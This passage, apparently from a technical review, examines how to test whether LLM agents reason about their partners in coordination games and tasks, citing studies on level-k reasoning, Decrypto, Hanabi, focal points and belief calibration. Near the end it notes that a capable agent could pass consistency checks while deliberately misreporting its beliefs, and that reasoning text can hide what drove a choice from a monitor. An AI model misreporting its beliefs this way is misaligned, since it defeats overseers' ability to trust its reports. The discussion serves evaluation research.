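| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models usually reached the right depth. Sonnet 4.6 was right only about half the time but within one level in over 90% of trials. It computed each best response correctly but stopped one step too early, mostly at targets beyond depth 4. The wording may have contributed, because from depth 5 on the prompts named the opponent's level instead of describing it.

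When the models had to infer the level, their scores fell sharply in the auction and the prize game. But the scoring probably exaggerates the problem, because it counted the best response to the opponent's intended action as correct, and the opponent often did something else.

In the prize game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-4 opponent intends to demand 16, but under Zhang and Sarkar's formula it does so only about 46% of the time and mostly demands 15, 14 or 13 the rest of the time. They scored 15, the best response to 16, as the correct answer. Against the opponent's actual mix of demands, 15 earns about 5.6 on average and 12 earns about 8.9, so a model that responded sensibly to the history would have failed the test.

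The same applies to the auction, where a level-4 opponent intends to bid 4 and does so about 63% of the time. A bid of 5 counts as correct and earns about 4.0, but a bid of 6 earns about 4.9. This fits the finding that models were within one level of the target in 77 to 90% of these trials. It may also explain why, at depth 10 in the number game, the models chose 70 instead of the correct 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 action. Against the noisy opponent, 50 earns about 68.3 on average and 70 earns 70.

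A developer who wants to know how well A learns from B's record should therefore score A's choice by its payoff against B's actual behaviour. For the migration, this means checking whether A commits when B's record implies at least a 75% chance that B will commit, whatever B's level of reasoning.

### Stated depth and acted depth

Zhang and Sarkar also compared the models' choices with their reasoning text. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the text without seeing the player's choice and copied out the player's stated prediction of its opponent's action. If a player predicted a level-5 action, its stated depth was 6. Its acted depth was the depth that matched its choice.

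When the prompt described the opponent, stated and acted depth were almost the same at every level. Sonnet 4.6's text and choices were one step short in the same places. By contrast, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* that GPT-4 and its predecessors sometimes overlooked or altered their own beliefs about the other player when they acted. The newer study probably somewhat overstates the agreement, because Zhang and Sarkar left out trials in which either depth was unclear, and confused reasoning is more likely to be unclear. With noisy histories, stated and acted depth diverged.

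In the history condition, models chose the target action more often when their text mentioned that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Qwen's accuracy was 29.6% in those trials and 12.4% in the others. Thinking about the opponent's expectations may help, or models may just mention them more often when the history is easy to read. Agreement between the text and the choice also doesn't show that the text reflects the process that produced the choice.

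### Depth changes with the opponent

Models often reason less deeply than they can. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, gave eight models a version of the two-thirds game and varied the description of the opponent. Most of the models could work out a best response to quite deep reasoners when told to. Without that instruction, they typically stopped at level 3 or 4. The table gives the most common level for three of the models, where "limit" means the model went straight to the equilibrium.

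| | Human | Another language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | limit | limit | limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2 | 4 | limit | limit |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | limit | limit |

All eight models chose the limit when playing against themselves, and none went beyond level 4 against a human. Some argued in their reasoning that a language model has learned from human text and so would play only about one level above people. Some worked out a deep answer but then chose a shallower one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 37% of runs with thinking turned on.

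A depth of reasoning measured against one kind of partner therefore doesn't apply to another. These models are old, but Kim's experiments found the same sensitivity to the kind of partner in a larger group. The result also supports the earlier worry about telling A and B that they are copies of one model.

Models can also adjust to an opponent that nobody has described to them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 language-model agents with 251 people in two repeated games. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Every subject played the employee against a program that tracked the subject's choices and allowed for how the subject would respond to its own choices. People earned an average of 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533. GPT-4.1 earned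 only 0.371, but 0.556 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

The second game was rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. As the program became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5's choices mostly matched those of a player one level above its opponent against all three programs, but people's choices clearly did so only against the level 0 program. The comparison favours the models because they saw a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember those rounds and choose within three seconds.

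Sohail and colleagues inferred depth by fitting several mathematical models of learning to each group's choices and seeing which fitted best. The best-fitting model can still describe the agent badly. For DeepSeek without the extra instruction, it was a simple learner that ignores the opponent's mind. In simulation, that learner worked in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict the employer first, made choices that best fitted a player with second-order beliefs, but its predictions were right less often than chance. A good fit to a model with second-order beliefs is therefore weak evidence that the agent has accurate ones.

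### Why matching games hide depth

All of Zhang and Sarkar's games reward a player for outguessing her opponents, but cooperation often rewards matching the other player's choice. Suppose A and B score 1 if they pick the same file format and 0 otherwise. The best response to any format is that same format, so if a level-0 player picks the first format, players at every higher level do too (a⁽ᵏ⁾ = a⁽⁰⁾ for every k in the notation above). We therefore can't tell even depth 0 from depth 1 from players' choices in this game.

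The original migration has the same property. If A commits, the developer learns that A expects B to commit, but not whether A thought about what B expects of A. In games like this, the choice depends on the option from which the reasoning starts, and A may start from an option because it stands out as a focal point.

Choices in other cooperative games reveal some depth of reasoning. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's third game is a payoff table with six options for each player, and both players always receive the same score. If one player starts from option K, the other's best response is B, which gives them 77 each. The best response to B is O (84), then E (85), M (91) and A (96). The best response to A is M again, so the players stay at that pair of options. Each best response raises the shared score until no change can improve it, so the sequence must settle and can't cycle through lower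 scores as it does in Ring 11–20. Once it settles, extra depth has no visible effect.

The developer can learn more from a cooperative game by adapting Kneeland's ring. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, run consecutive stages of a pipeline, and each chooses format 1, 2 or 3. A needs the same format as B. B needs the format one above C's, and C needs the format one above D's, where the format above 3 is 1. A client's contract tells D which format to use, and no agent gains by outguessing another.

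If the contract says 1, C should pick 2, B should pick 3 and A should pick 3. If it says 2, C should pick 3, and B and A should pick 1. To get both right by reasoning, A has to expect that B expects that C expects D to follow the contract, which is a third-order expectation. A would be wrong in both cases if it copied D's format or C's. The developer can also tell A that C is an old script that always uses format 1. A should then pick 2 whatever the contract says. If it doesn't, it is probably following the tables without considering who is at each stage.

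### Does depth carry over to cooperation?

In experiments with people, depth of reasoning in one game has been a poor guide to depth in another. Chen and colleagues had the same subjects play ring games and number-guessing games. When subjects faced rational computers, about 38% showed the same depth in both, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. When they faced other people's recorded choices, agreement was no better than chance. An earlier experiment by Cerigioni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between subjects' depth in ring games and in the two-thirds game. Depth therefore seems to be somewhat stable across games when people know what to expect of their opponents, but hardly stable when they don't.

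The main evidence for language models comes from Zhang and Sarkar's study, in which three of the four models did well in all four games when told the opponent's level. Those three could evidently follow a chain of best responses in different settings. But all the games were competitive, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli leave open whether a model's depth of reasoning varies with the kind of situation. No result here shows that a model with a high score in Ring 11–20 will form the right expectations about a partner it is trying to help.

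There is also reason to expect a difference because a player in a competitive game wants to be exactly one step ahead, as GPT-5 was in rock, paper, scissors. In the migration, A gains nothing from being a step ahead of B and may lose by it. In Strzalecki's model of the electronic mail game, the deepest reasoners could be the ones who never commit. So greater depth is not in itself a reason to trust A with the migration.

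Competitive games can still help show what A is capable of. If A can't follow two steps in Ring 11–20 when told exactly what its opponents are like, it probably won't manage two steps with B from a message log. If it can, the developer has ruled out one explanation for a later failure. She still needs to find out what A expects of B, which she can do more directly by changing the evidence about B in the migration and recording when A commits.

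## Testing agents together on cooperative tasks

A developer can also run A and B together on a practice task and see whether they succeed. This adds to a question test because nobody prompts A to think about its partner, and A's expectations matter only if they change what it does. But the result depends on both agents. A pair can succeed even if neither agent has thought about the other, or fail because one of them planned badly, even if each knew exactly what the other expected.

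### Decrypto

Decrypto is a board game in which two players pass coded messages while a third tries to break the code. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) turns it into a test for language models. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane, which Eve never sees. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, say 4-1-3, and gives a public hint for each digit, so her hints must suggest plane, star and thunder. Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone learns the answer. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns.

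Alice needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't, even though Eve can study all the earlier hints. Bob can use this to infer the code. Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well, but Eve would guess the first with probability 0.6 if it were correct, and the second with probability 0.2 if it were correct. If Alice worries about Eve, she is less likely to give these hints for the first code. In the simplest version of Lupu and colleagues' mathematical model, Bob weights each code by the probability that Eve would miss it. The weights are 0.4 and 0.8, so he gives the second code a probability of two thirds.

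To do this, Bob needs a second-order expectation about what Alice expects Eve to guess. He doesn't need it on the eighth turn if Eve has not yet guessed right, because a single correct guess can no longer make Alice and Bob lose the game. Alice can then ignore Eve, and Bob should treat the two codes as equally likely.

### Copies and unfamiliar partners

Lupu and colleagues also wrote two simple programs that play Decrypto without a language model. Both use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. As Alice, each program picks a hint at random from the K words most similar to the keyword, excluding any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword.

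When both players use the same embeddings, Bob never makes a mistake, because Alice has already checked each hint with the measure he uses. Raising K makes the hints more obscure to Eve without causing Bob any errors, so the pair becomes very strong even though neither program represents what the other believes.

Self-play, in which an agent partners a copy of itself, cannot show whether the agent can allow for a partner with different word associations, but cross-play between different agents can. Lupu and colleagues paired an Alice that used GloVe word embeddings with a Bob that used Word2Vec. Once K was above 128, most games ended because Bob had guessed wrong twice. In GloVe, for example, "oil" is the 50th most similar word to "fire", but it isn't among the thousand most similar in Word2Vec. The programs had no way to allow for such differences.

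Self-play doesn't always greatly overstate how well agents cooperate with others. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. All five learned by the same method, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would drive with agents built by someone else.

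Language models also did about as well with each other in Decrypto as with copies, and the number of misunderstandings depended mostly on which model played Bob. They may have similar associations because they learned from much of the same text. If so, swapping one language model for another is a weaker test than it looks. People are a harder one. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human pairs and replayed the human Alice's hints to other Bobs:

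| Bob | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.0 |
| Word2Vec program | 0% | 2.7 |

The replay favours the human Bobs somewhat, because each Alice chose her hints for the person she was playing with and could not adjust them to a new partner. These models are also old.

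### What the players thought Eve knew

Lupu and colleagues also paused games to ask the models about beliefs. In one experiment, they questioned Eve, the interceptor, in three separate runs. In the first, she guessed the four keywords. In the second, they told her the real keywords and asked what she had thought they were. In the third, they asked what a second interceptor would have thought. They used only turns on which her first guess had been wrong.

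Most models passed a lenient version, which required only an answer different from the real keywords. No model scored above 10% on the strict version, which required the answer to match Eve's original guess. The strict version is harsh because the three runs were separate, so a model asked what it "had thought" had no record of its earlier guess and had to work out what it would have said.

In the second experiment, which bears more directly on cooperation, the researchers asked Alice what Eve would guess after Alice had given hints. Eve was right on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted she would be right on nearly all of them. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve knows nothing and has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Reminding Alice that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

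Models made the same error with Josue's story in FANToM, where they credited somebody else with their own knowledge. Alice also didn't act on this expectation, since she should have chosen different hints if she really expected Eve to break the code. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both reasoning models, did worse here than the older Llama, so a developer shouldn't assume that a newer model avoids the problem.

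### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Completing all five stacks scores 25, and three wrong plays end the game.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of copies. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. They report that earlier agents trained specifically for Hanabi scored about 24 with a copy but much less with unfamiliar partners. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, note that recent training methods have almost closed this gap. Mixed teams of language models scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored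 when each played with its own copies, so the models don't seem to depend on private conventions. But a capable model could also raise a mixed team's score by keeping better track of the cards.

Scores in Hanabi also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games run by Ramesh and colleagues, but 6 in an earlier benchmark. In ten runs of one five-player game, Grok-3-mini scored 14.5 with a list of what each card could still be, 15.4 without the list, and 16.1 with the list and an instruction to calculate probabilities from it. The model apparently made little use of the list until it was told to.

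Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure the players' expectations as well as their scores. Whenever a player gave a hint, they recorded why she gave it, how the recipient understood it, and how she expected him to understand it. Another language model then judged how well these statements agreed. The recipient got a first-order score for understanding the reason, and the hinter got a second-order score for predicting his interpretation. Liang and colleagues put all scores, including points in the game, on a scale from 0 to 100. Four of their 14 models illustrate the results:

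| | Game | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.3 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |

Across the 14 models, the game score correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more than predicting how the partner will understand you. They may be right, but with so few models the difference between the correlations could easily be chance, and generally stronger models might do better on everything. Llama 3.3 70B predicted its partners' interpretations better than DeepSeek-R1 did, yet scored less than a quarter as many points. Something else must have held it back, such as difficulty keeping track of the cards or choosing when to take a risk.

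Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, gave some models a "belief graph", a written summary of what each player knew and what each thought the others knew. In their hardest scenario, a player gets a hint about his green card, probably a 3, when only the green 1 is on the table. The hint looks like a signal to play the card, but he should wait, because his partner holds the green 2 and expects it to go first.

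Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, waited correctly in 80% of trials with the graph and 10% without it. It scored 12.5% with an outdated graph and 4.2% with a false one, so it evidently relied on the graph's contents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, was correct in about 20% of trials whatever the prompt contained. It reached 100% only when a planning program used the graph to rank three actions and the model had to choose one of them. It scored 0% with a random shortlist, so narrowing the choice was not enough by itself.

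Neither success shows that the model formed a second-order expectation. The graph included the instruction "Do not play card 3", so the weak model may have only followed that instruction. For the stronger model, the planner had already done the reasoning. Even correct advice could make a model less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B was right in all 20 trials without the shortlist and in all 20 when it had to follow the shortlist, but in only 2 of 20 when it could overrule it.

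Asking agents to write down their expectations can also either help or hurt coordination. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a city. In some runs, each agent also wrote down what it expected the others to do. This sometimes helped the stronger models, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse as a result.

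### When one agent over-thinks the other

Suppose agents A and B must run their backups in different time slots, early or late, because the server can't handle both at once. Last night they both chose early, and both backups failed. Each agent's next choice depends on its order of reasoning, which works like a level in the level-k model. An order-0 agent assumes its partner will choose early again, so it switches to late. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch to late, so it chooses early again. An order-2 agent expects its partner to choose early again, so it switches to late.

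| | B is order 0 (switches) | B is order 1 (stays) | B is order 2 (switches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is order 0 (switches) | Both late, fail | Succeed | Both late, fail |
| A is order 1 (stays) | Succeed | Both early, fail | Succeed |
| A is order 2 (switches) | Both late, fail | Succeed | Both late, fail |

An agent does well when its partner reasons exactly one order above or below it. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed together, for example. Two order-1 agents fail every night because each keeps waiting for the other to move, and two order-2 agents also fail, although each has thought carefully about the other.

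In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents of each order from Llama 3.3 70B and had pairs of them play this game for 15 rounds. Each agent earned 5 points when the two choices differed, and every game started from a failed round. Pairs one order apart scored the maximum of 75, and all other pairs scored 0. In a cooking task with a limit of 100 steps, two order-2 agents took 84 steps on average, and an order-0 agent with an order-1 partner took 44.

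The effect depends on each action having one right reply and on the agents reliably finding it. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random, pairs of order-0 and order-2 agents averaged 64, while pairs of order-1 and order-2 agents averaged only 46.5. The researchers also built each agent to reason at a fixed order, which an ordinary agent may not do.

To avoid the mismatch, they designed an agent that estimates its partner's order. Each round, the agent predicts what three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, would do. It picks one of the predictions, chooses the action that fits it, and then checks all three against what the real partner did. In one version, it always uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest mistakes so far. In the other, called Hedge, each imaginary partner has a weight, and the agent picks one at random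 in proportion to the weights. A wrong prediction multiplies the weight by e⁻¹, about 0.37. If order 1 predicts correctly in the first round and the others don't, the probabilities go from a third each to 0.58 for order 1 and 0.21 for each of the others. After a second such round, order 1 has 0.79.

Both versions scored at least 70 out of 75 with every fixed partner. But self-play revealed a weakness in the version that trusts the best predictor. Two copies of it scored 0 because they revised their opinions in step and kept making the same choice. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random choices broke the symmetry.

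Orders 0 and 2 lead to the same choices in the two-slot game, as they do in the coin-claiming game, but the adaptive agent only needs to know which choice its partner will make.

### Matching without communicating

Agents can also succeed by converging on a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

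They measured agreement with the coordination index (CI), the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, then

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten agents choose among five file formats, with six picking the first, two the second, one the third and one the fourth. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying this by the number of options, five, gives a normalised index of 1.78. Random choices give about 1 on average, and with five options complete agreement gives 5.

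When told to "pick", players simply chose an option. When told to "coordinate", they earned points only if they matched a partner. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
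| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models mostly did as well as people or better, but they agreed almost as much when they had no reason to match anybody. Having a partner raised people's index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, and the models' by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from already having similar preferences.

This also helps explain why models from one family agreed more with each other than a mixture of families did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled several families, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also lowered the index. Under "coordinate", it was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

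GPT-oss-120B did no better at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, and sometimes did worse. Its longer explanations often ended with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Other models failed to match people's choices because their reasoning was too sophisticated. When people had to guess which of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, they mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

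Shared habits help only if the task rewards matching choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner ran on the same model and had them play single rounds without communicating. A score of 0 meant the worst equilibrium in which both copies play the same way, 1 meant the best joint outcome and −1 meant the worst joint outcome. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every kind of game. Several smaller models did well when the copies had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. Two copies that reason the same way from the same information tend to make the same choice, even when both know it is a mistake.

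### Separating the causes of a joint score

Suppose A and B are copies of one model and commit together on 95 of 100 practice nights. Each may have expected the other to commit, both may have a habit of committing, or both may have picked the first option listed, which was to commit. If they had failed on most nights, they might have lacked the right expectations, or had them and mismanaged the work.

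Measuring how well agents predict each other wouldn't be enough to explain why a pair succeeds or fails. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares two agents whose accuracy at predicting their partner's next move differed by at most 0.01, yet one acted on its predictions more consistently and duplicated its partner's work less often. To find the cause, the developer has to change one thing at a time.

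**Swapping partners** shows whether A's success depends on B being a copy of A. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Every pairing with one small model ended in mutual defection. It made sense for the larger models to defect against a defector, but self-play would not have shown that they do so.

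However, testing A with a new partner reveals little if A takes no risks. *The Convention Gap* (2026) examines whether players in a card game read more into hints than their literal content. It compares how often plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail based on the literal content alone. For GPT-5.4 playing with seven rule-based partners, the difference was almost exactly zero. An agent that plays only cards the hints have proved safe will always get this result, whether or not it understands its partner's habits. The practice task therefore needs some nights on which A has to rely on B.

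Lupu and colleagues point out that testing n models in Decrypto's three roles takes n³ combinations, so trying them all soon takes a lot of compute. The developer will learn more from a few partners that each remove a possible shortcut, such as a model from another family, a fixed script, and an agent she knows to reason at order 1.

Changing the names and order of the options removes agreement based on either. If A and B see five formats in the same order and both pick the first, they always match. If the developer shuffles each agent's list separately, the same habit produces a match only one time in five. Shuffling the list once and giving both agents the same new order would not expose the habit. The developer should also rename the formats, in case the model tends to pick a particular name.

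An evaluator can hide or reveal information to help distinguish missing expectations from poor planning. She can remove every mention of B and see whether A makes the same choice, as the models mostly did under "pick". She can also give both agents all the private information, as Juneja and colleagues did in their household tasks, so that neither has to work out what the other knows. If the agents still fail, the problem is probably planning.

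**Planting false information about B** tests whether a particular expectation affects A's choice. Suppose B commits on 90% of nights when A's message reaches it and never commits otherwise, and messages nearly always arrive. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do in the original migration, where A needs a probability of at least 0.75:

| What the developer tells A | A always commits | A goes by B's overall record | A also works out what B expects |
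|---|---|---|---|
| Record 90%, message arrived | Commits | Commits | Commits |
| Record 60%, message arrived | Commits | Holds back | Holds back |
| Record 90%, message lost | Commits | Commits | Holds back |

Only the last row distinguishes an agent that uses a second-order expectation from one that follows B's record. The developer can give A this report on nights when the message did arrive. B then behaves as usual, so any drop in the joint score is due to A's behavior.

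The false report must be consistent with everything else A can see. In one of Sun and colleagues' trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected that a false belief graph contradicted the cards on the table, ignored the graph and correctly waited. If A's log contains a delivery receipt from B, A may likewise reject a report that contradicts it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that B's expectations don't affect A's decisions.

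## Reading beliefs from reports, reasoning traces and internal activations

The developer can learn whether A's choices respond to evidence about B by changing that evidence, but only over many practice nights. She still doesn't know what A expects of B after reading a particular night's log. To find out, she can ask A, read the reasoning A writes before it acts, or measure A's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

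Reports, reasoning traces and activations can disagree about what an agent believes. Suppose A says that B will commit with probability 0.9, but then does not commit itself. A classifier trained on A's activations puts A's estimate at 0.6. If A based its choice on 0.6, it acted sensibly and its report was wrong. If A's real estimate was 0.9, its report was accurate and its choice was a mistake.

### Asking the agent

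Asking A for a probability can change what A does next, because A may not have thought about B until then. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking for the belief in one conversation and the decision in another, with the same information in both. A may reason differently in the two conversations, and Smolin and Wilder found that such differences can change a model's answer a lot, so the developer should ask each question several times.

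Yamin and colleagues then check whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decisions, without needing to know how the model weighs costs and benefits.

A stated probability should reflect everything the agent knows that bears on its choice. Suppose A reports a 0.7 probability that B will commit on each of 100 nights, and B commits on 70 of them. The reports look perfectly calibrated. But B commits on 45 of the 50 nights when A commits, and on only 25 of the 50 when A holds back. B was much more likely to commit when A did, yet A reported 0.7 every night, so A had information that it left out of its reports.

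Choices should also move with the stated probability. A should commit at least as often when it says 0.8 as when it says 0.7.

Yamin and colleagues ran both checks on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in four medical tasks where the model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the check on left-out information, though the failure was small for the strongest models. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly broke the pattern in one.

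The researchers prove that an agent's data pass both checks exactly when a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have produced the data. They point out that a capable agent could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Stated probabilities should also be consistent with each other. If A says that its message arrived with probability 0.9, and that B will commit with probability 0.9 if the message arrived and 0.1 if it didn't, then A should put the overall probability that B commits at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the medical tasks, models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model did, and the models that did well on the decision checks didn't necessarily do well on this one.

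*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a related check that looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they are certain to lose money. If A gives 0.7 to "B will commit" and 0.5 to "B will hold back", it should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B commits and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if B holds back. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1. An agent that fails this check doesn't have a usable probability for the developer to compare with 0.75.

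### Scoring reports against the evidence

Coherent reports can still be wrong. If the developer knows how the evidence arises, she can use Bayes's rule to calculate what A should believe. Suppose the channel delivers 60% of messages, and B's system automatically confirms each message it receives over the same channel. If A sends a message and gets no confirmation, the probability that the message arrived falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.375, by the same calculation as in the electronic mail game. A has ignored the missing confirmation if it still reports 0.6, and overreacted to it if it reports 0.1.

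Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, made this kind of comparison for Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 stated beliefs about the opponent's hand with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's betting. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only reference. When its beliefs changed, the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). An agent like this might react to B's silence, but by an amount that has little to do with how often the channel fails.

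*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measures the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the two estimates, so saying 0.6 when the right answer is 0.375 gives a distance of 0.225. Across all their decisions in several games, three language models were on average 0.25 to 0.29 away from the reference. A player that never updated its starting belief would have been only 0.17 to 0.18 away.

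The overall comparison includes each player's first decision of a hand, when the starting belief is exactly right. On later decisions, after opponents had acted, the models were 0.42 to 0.43 away from the reference and the player that never learned was 0.42 to 0.49 away. The models therefore learned little or nothing from their opponents' actions. The reference assumes that opponents play an equilibrium strategy, so a model could score worse for sensibly expecting ordinary mistakes. The developer's reference for message delivery doesn't need this assumption, because she can measure how often the channel fails.

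### What reasoning text shows and leaves out

Reports are answers to questions, but reasoning text can show whether A considered B without prompting. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, collects three views of each decision in games of Texas Hold'em poker. Before acting, each agent writes a short explanation and a structured record of its intended action and reasons. It also scores every opponent on traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to take risks, and updates the scores during the game. Other language models and a rule-based program then check these records against facts such as the strength of the hand and the price of staying in.

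The auditors called an explanation rationalised if it contradicted the action or the state of the game, gave an implausible reason, or left out a belief that mattered. Most explanations were faithful before the shared cards appeared, but rationalised ones then became much more common and stayed so for the rest of the hand. The auditors also had trouble in these more complicated positions. Across all positions, the language models' scores had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.39 with the program's. When the models audited opponent profiles, though, they nearly always judged correctly whether a trait score was too high or too low. A developer who uses one model to audit another's reasoning should therefore ask it whether a score is too high or too low, and put little weight on its marks out of ten.

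Here, "faithful" means only that the explanation fits the action and the cards. As with stated and acted depth in games, this fit doesn't show that the explanation gives the real reason for the choice.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the agents used their opponent profiles by raising or lowering one trait score and leaving everything else unchanged. This changed about 26 to 27% of actions, and nearly nine in ten of those changes were in the expected direction, so the agents evidently relied on the profiles to some extent. But the agents could read the profiles when they chose, so the experiment provides little evidence about beliefs that an agent never writes down. The profiles also described how opponents play, not what they expect of the agent.

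Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's reasoning text can leave out what drove its answer. Sobotka and colleagues found that, in games with two options, their models strongly favoured the option labelled "A", even when the researchers changed which option had that label. An agent would be unlikely to mention this bias, and could write thoughtful reasoning about its partner but still choose based on the label.

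Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when a model settles on a choice during its reasoning. A single agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. It had no partner, so the results are about an agent's beliefs about its surroundings. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it pick a move. In the typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning text. In 753 decisions the text also contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in all but 0.13% of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).

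The reasoning still influenced the choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had so far given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. So what A writes can shape its choice without showing when A made it. A monitor that waits for A to write "I will commit" may detect the choice several hundred words after A made it.

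### Training a probe

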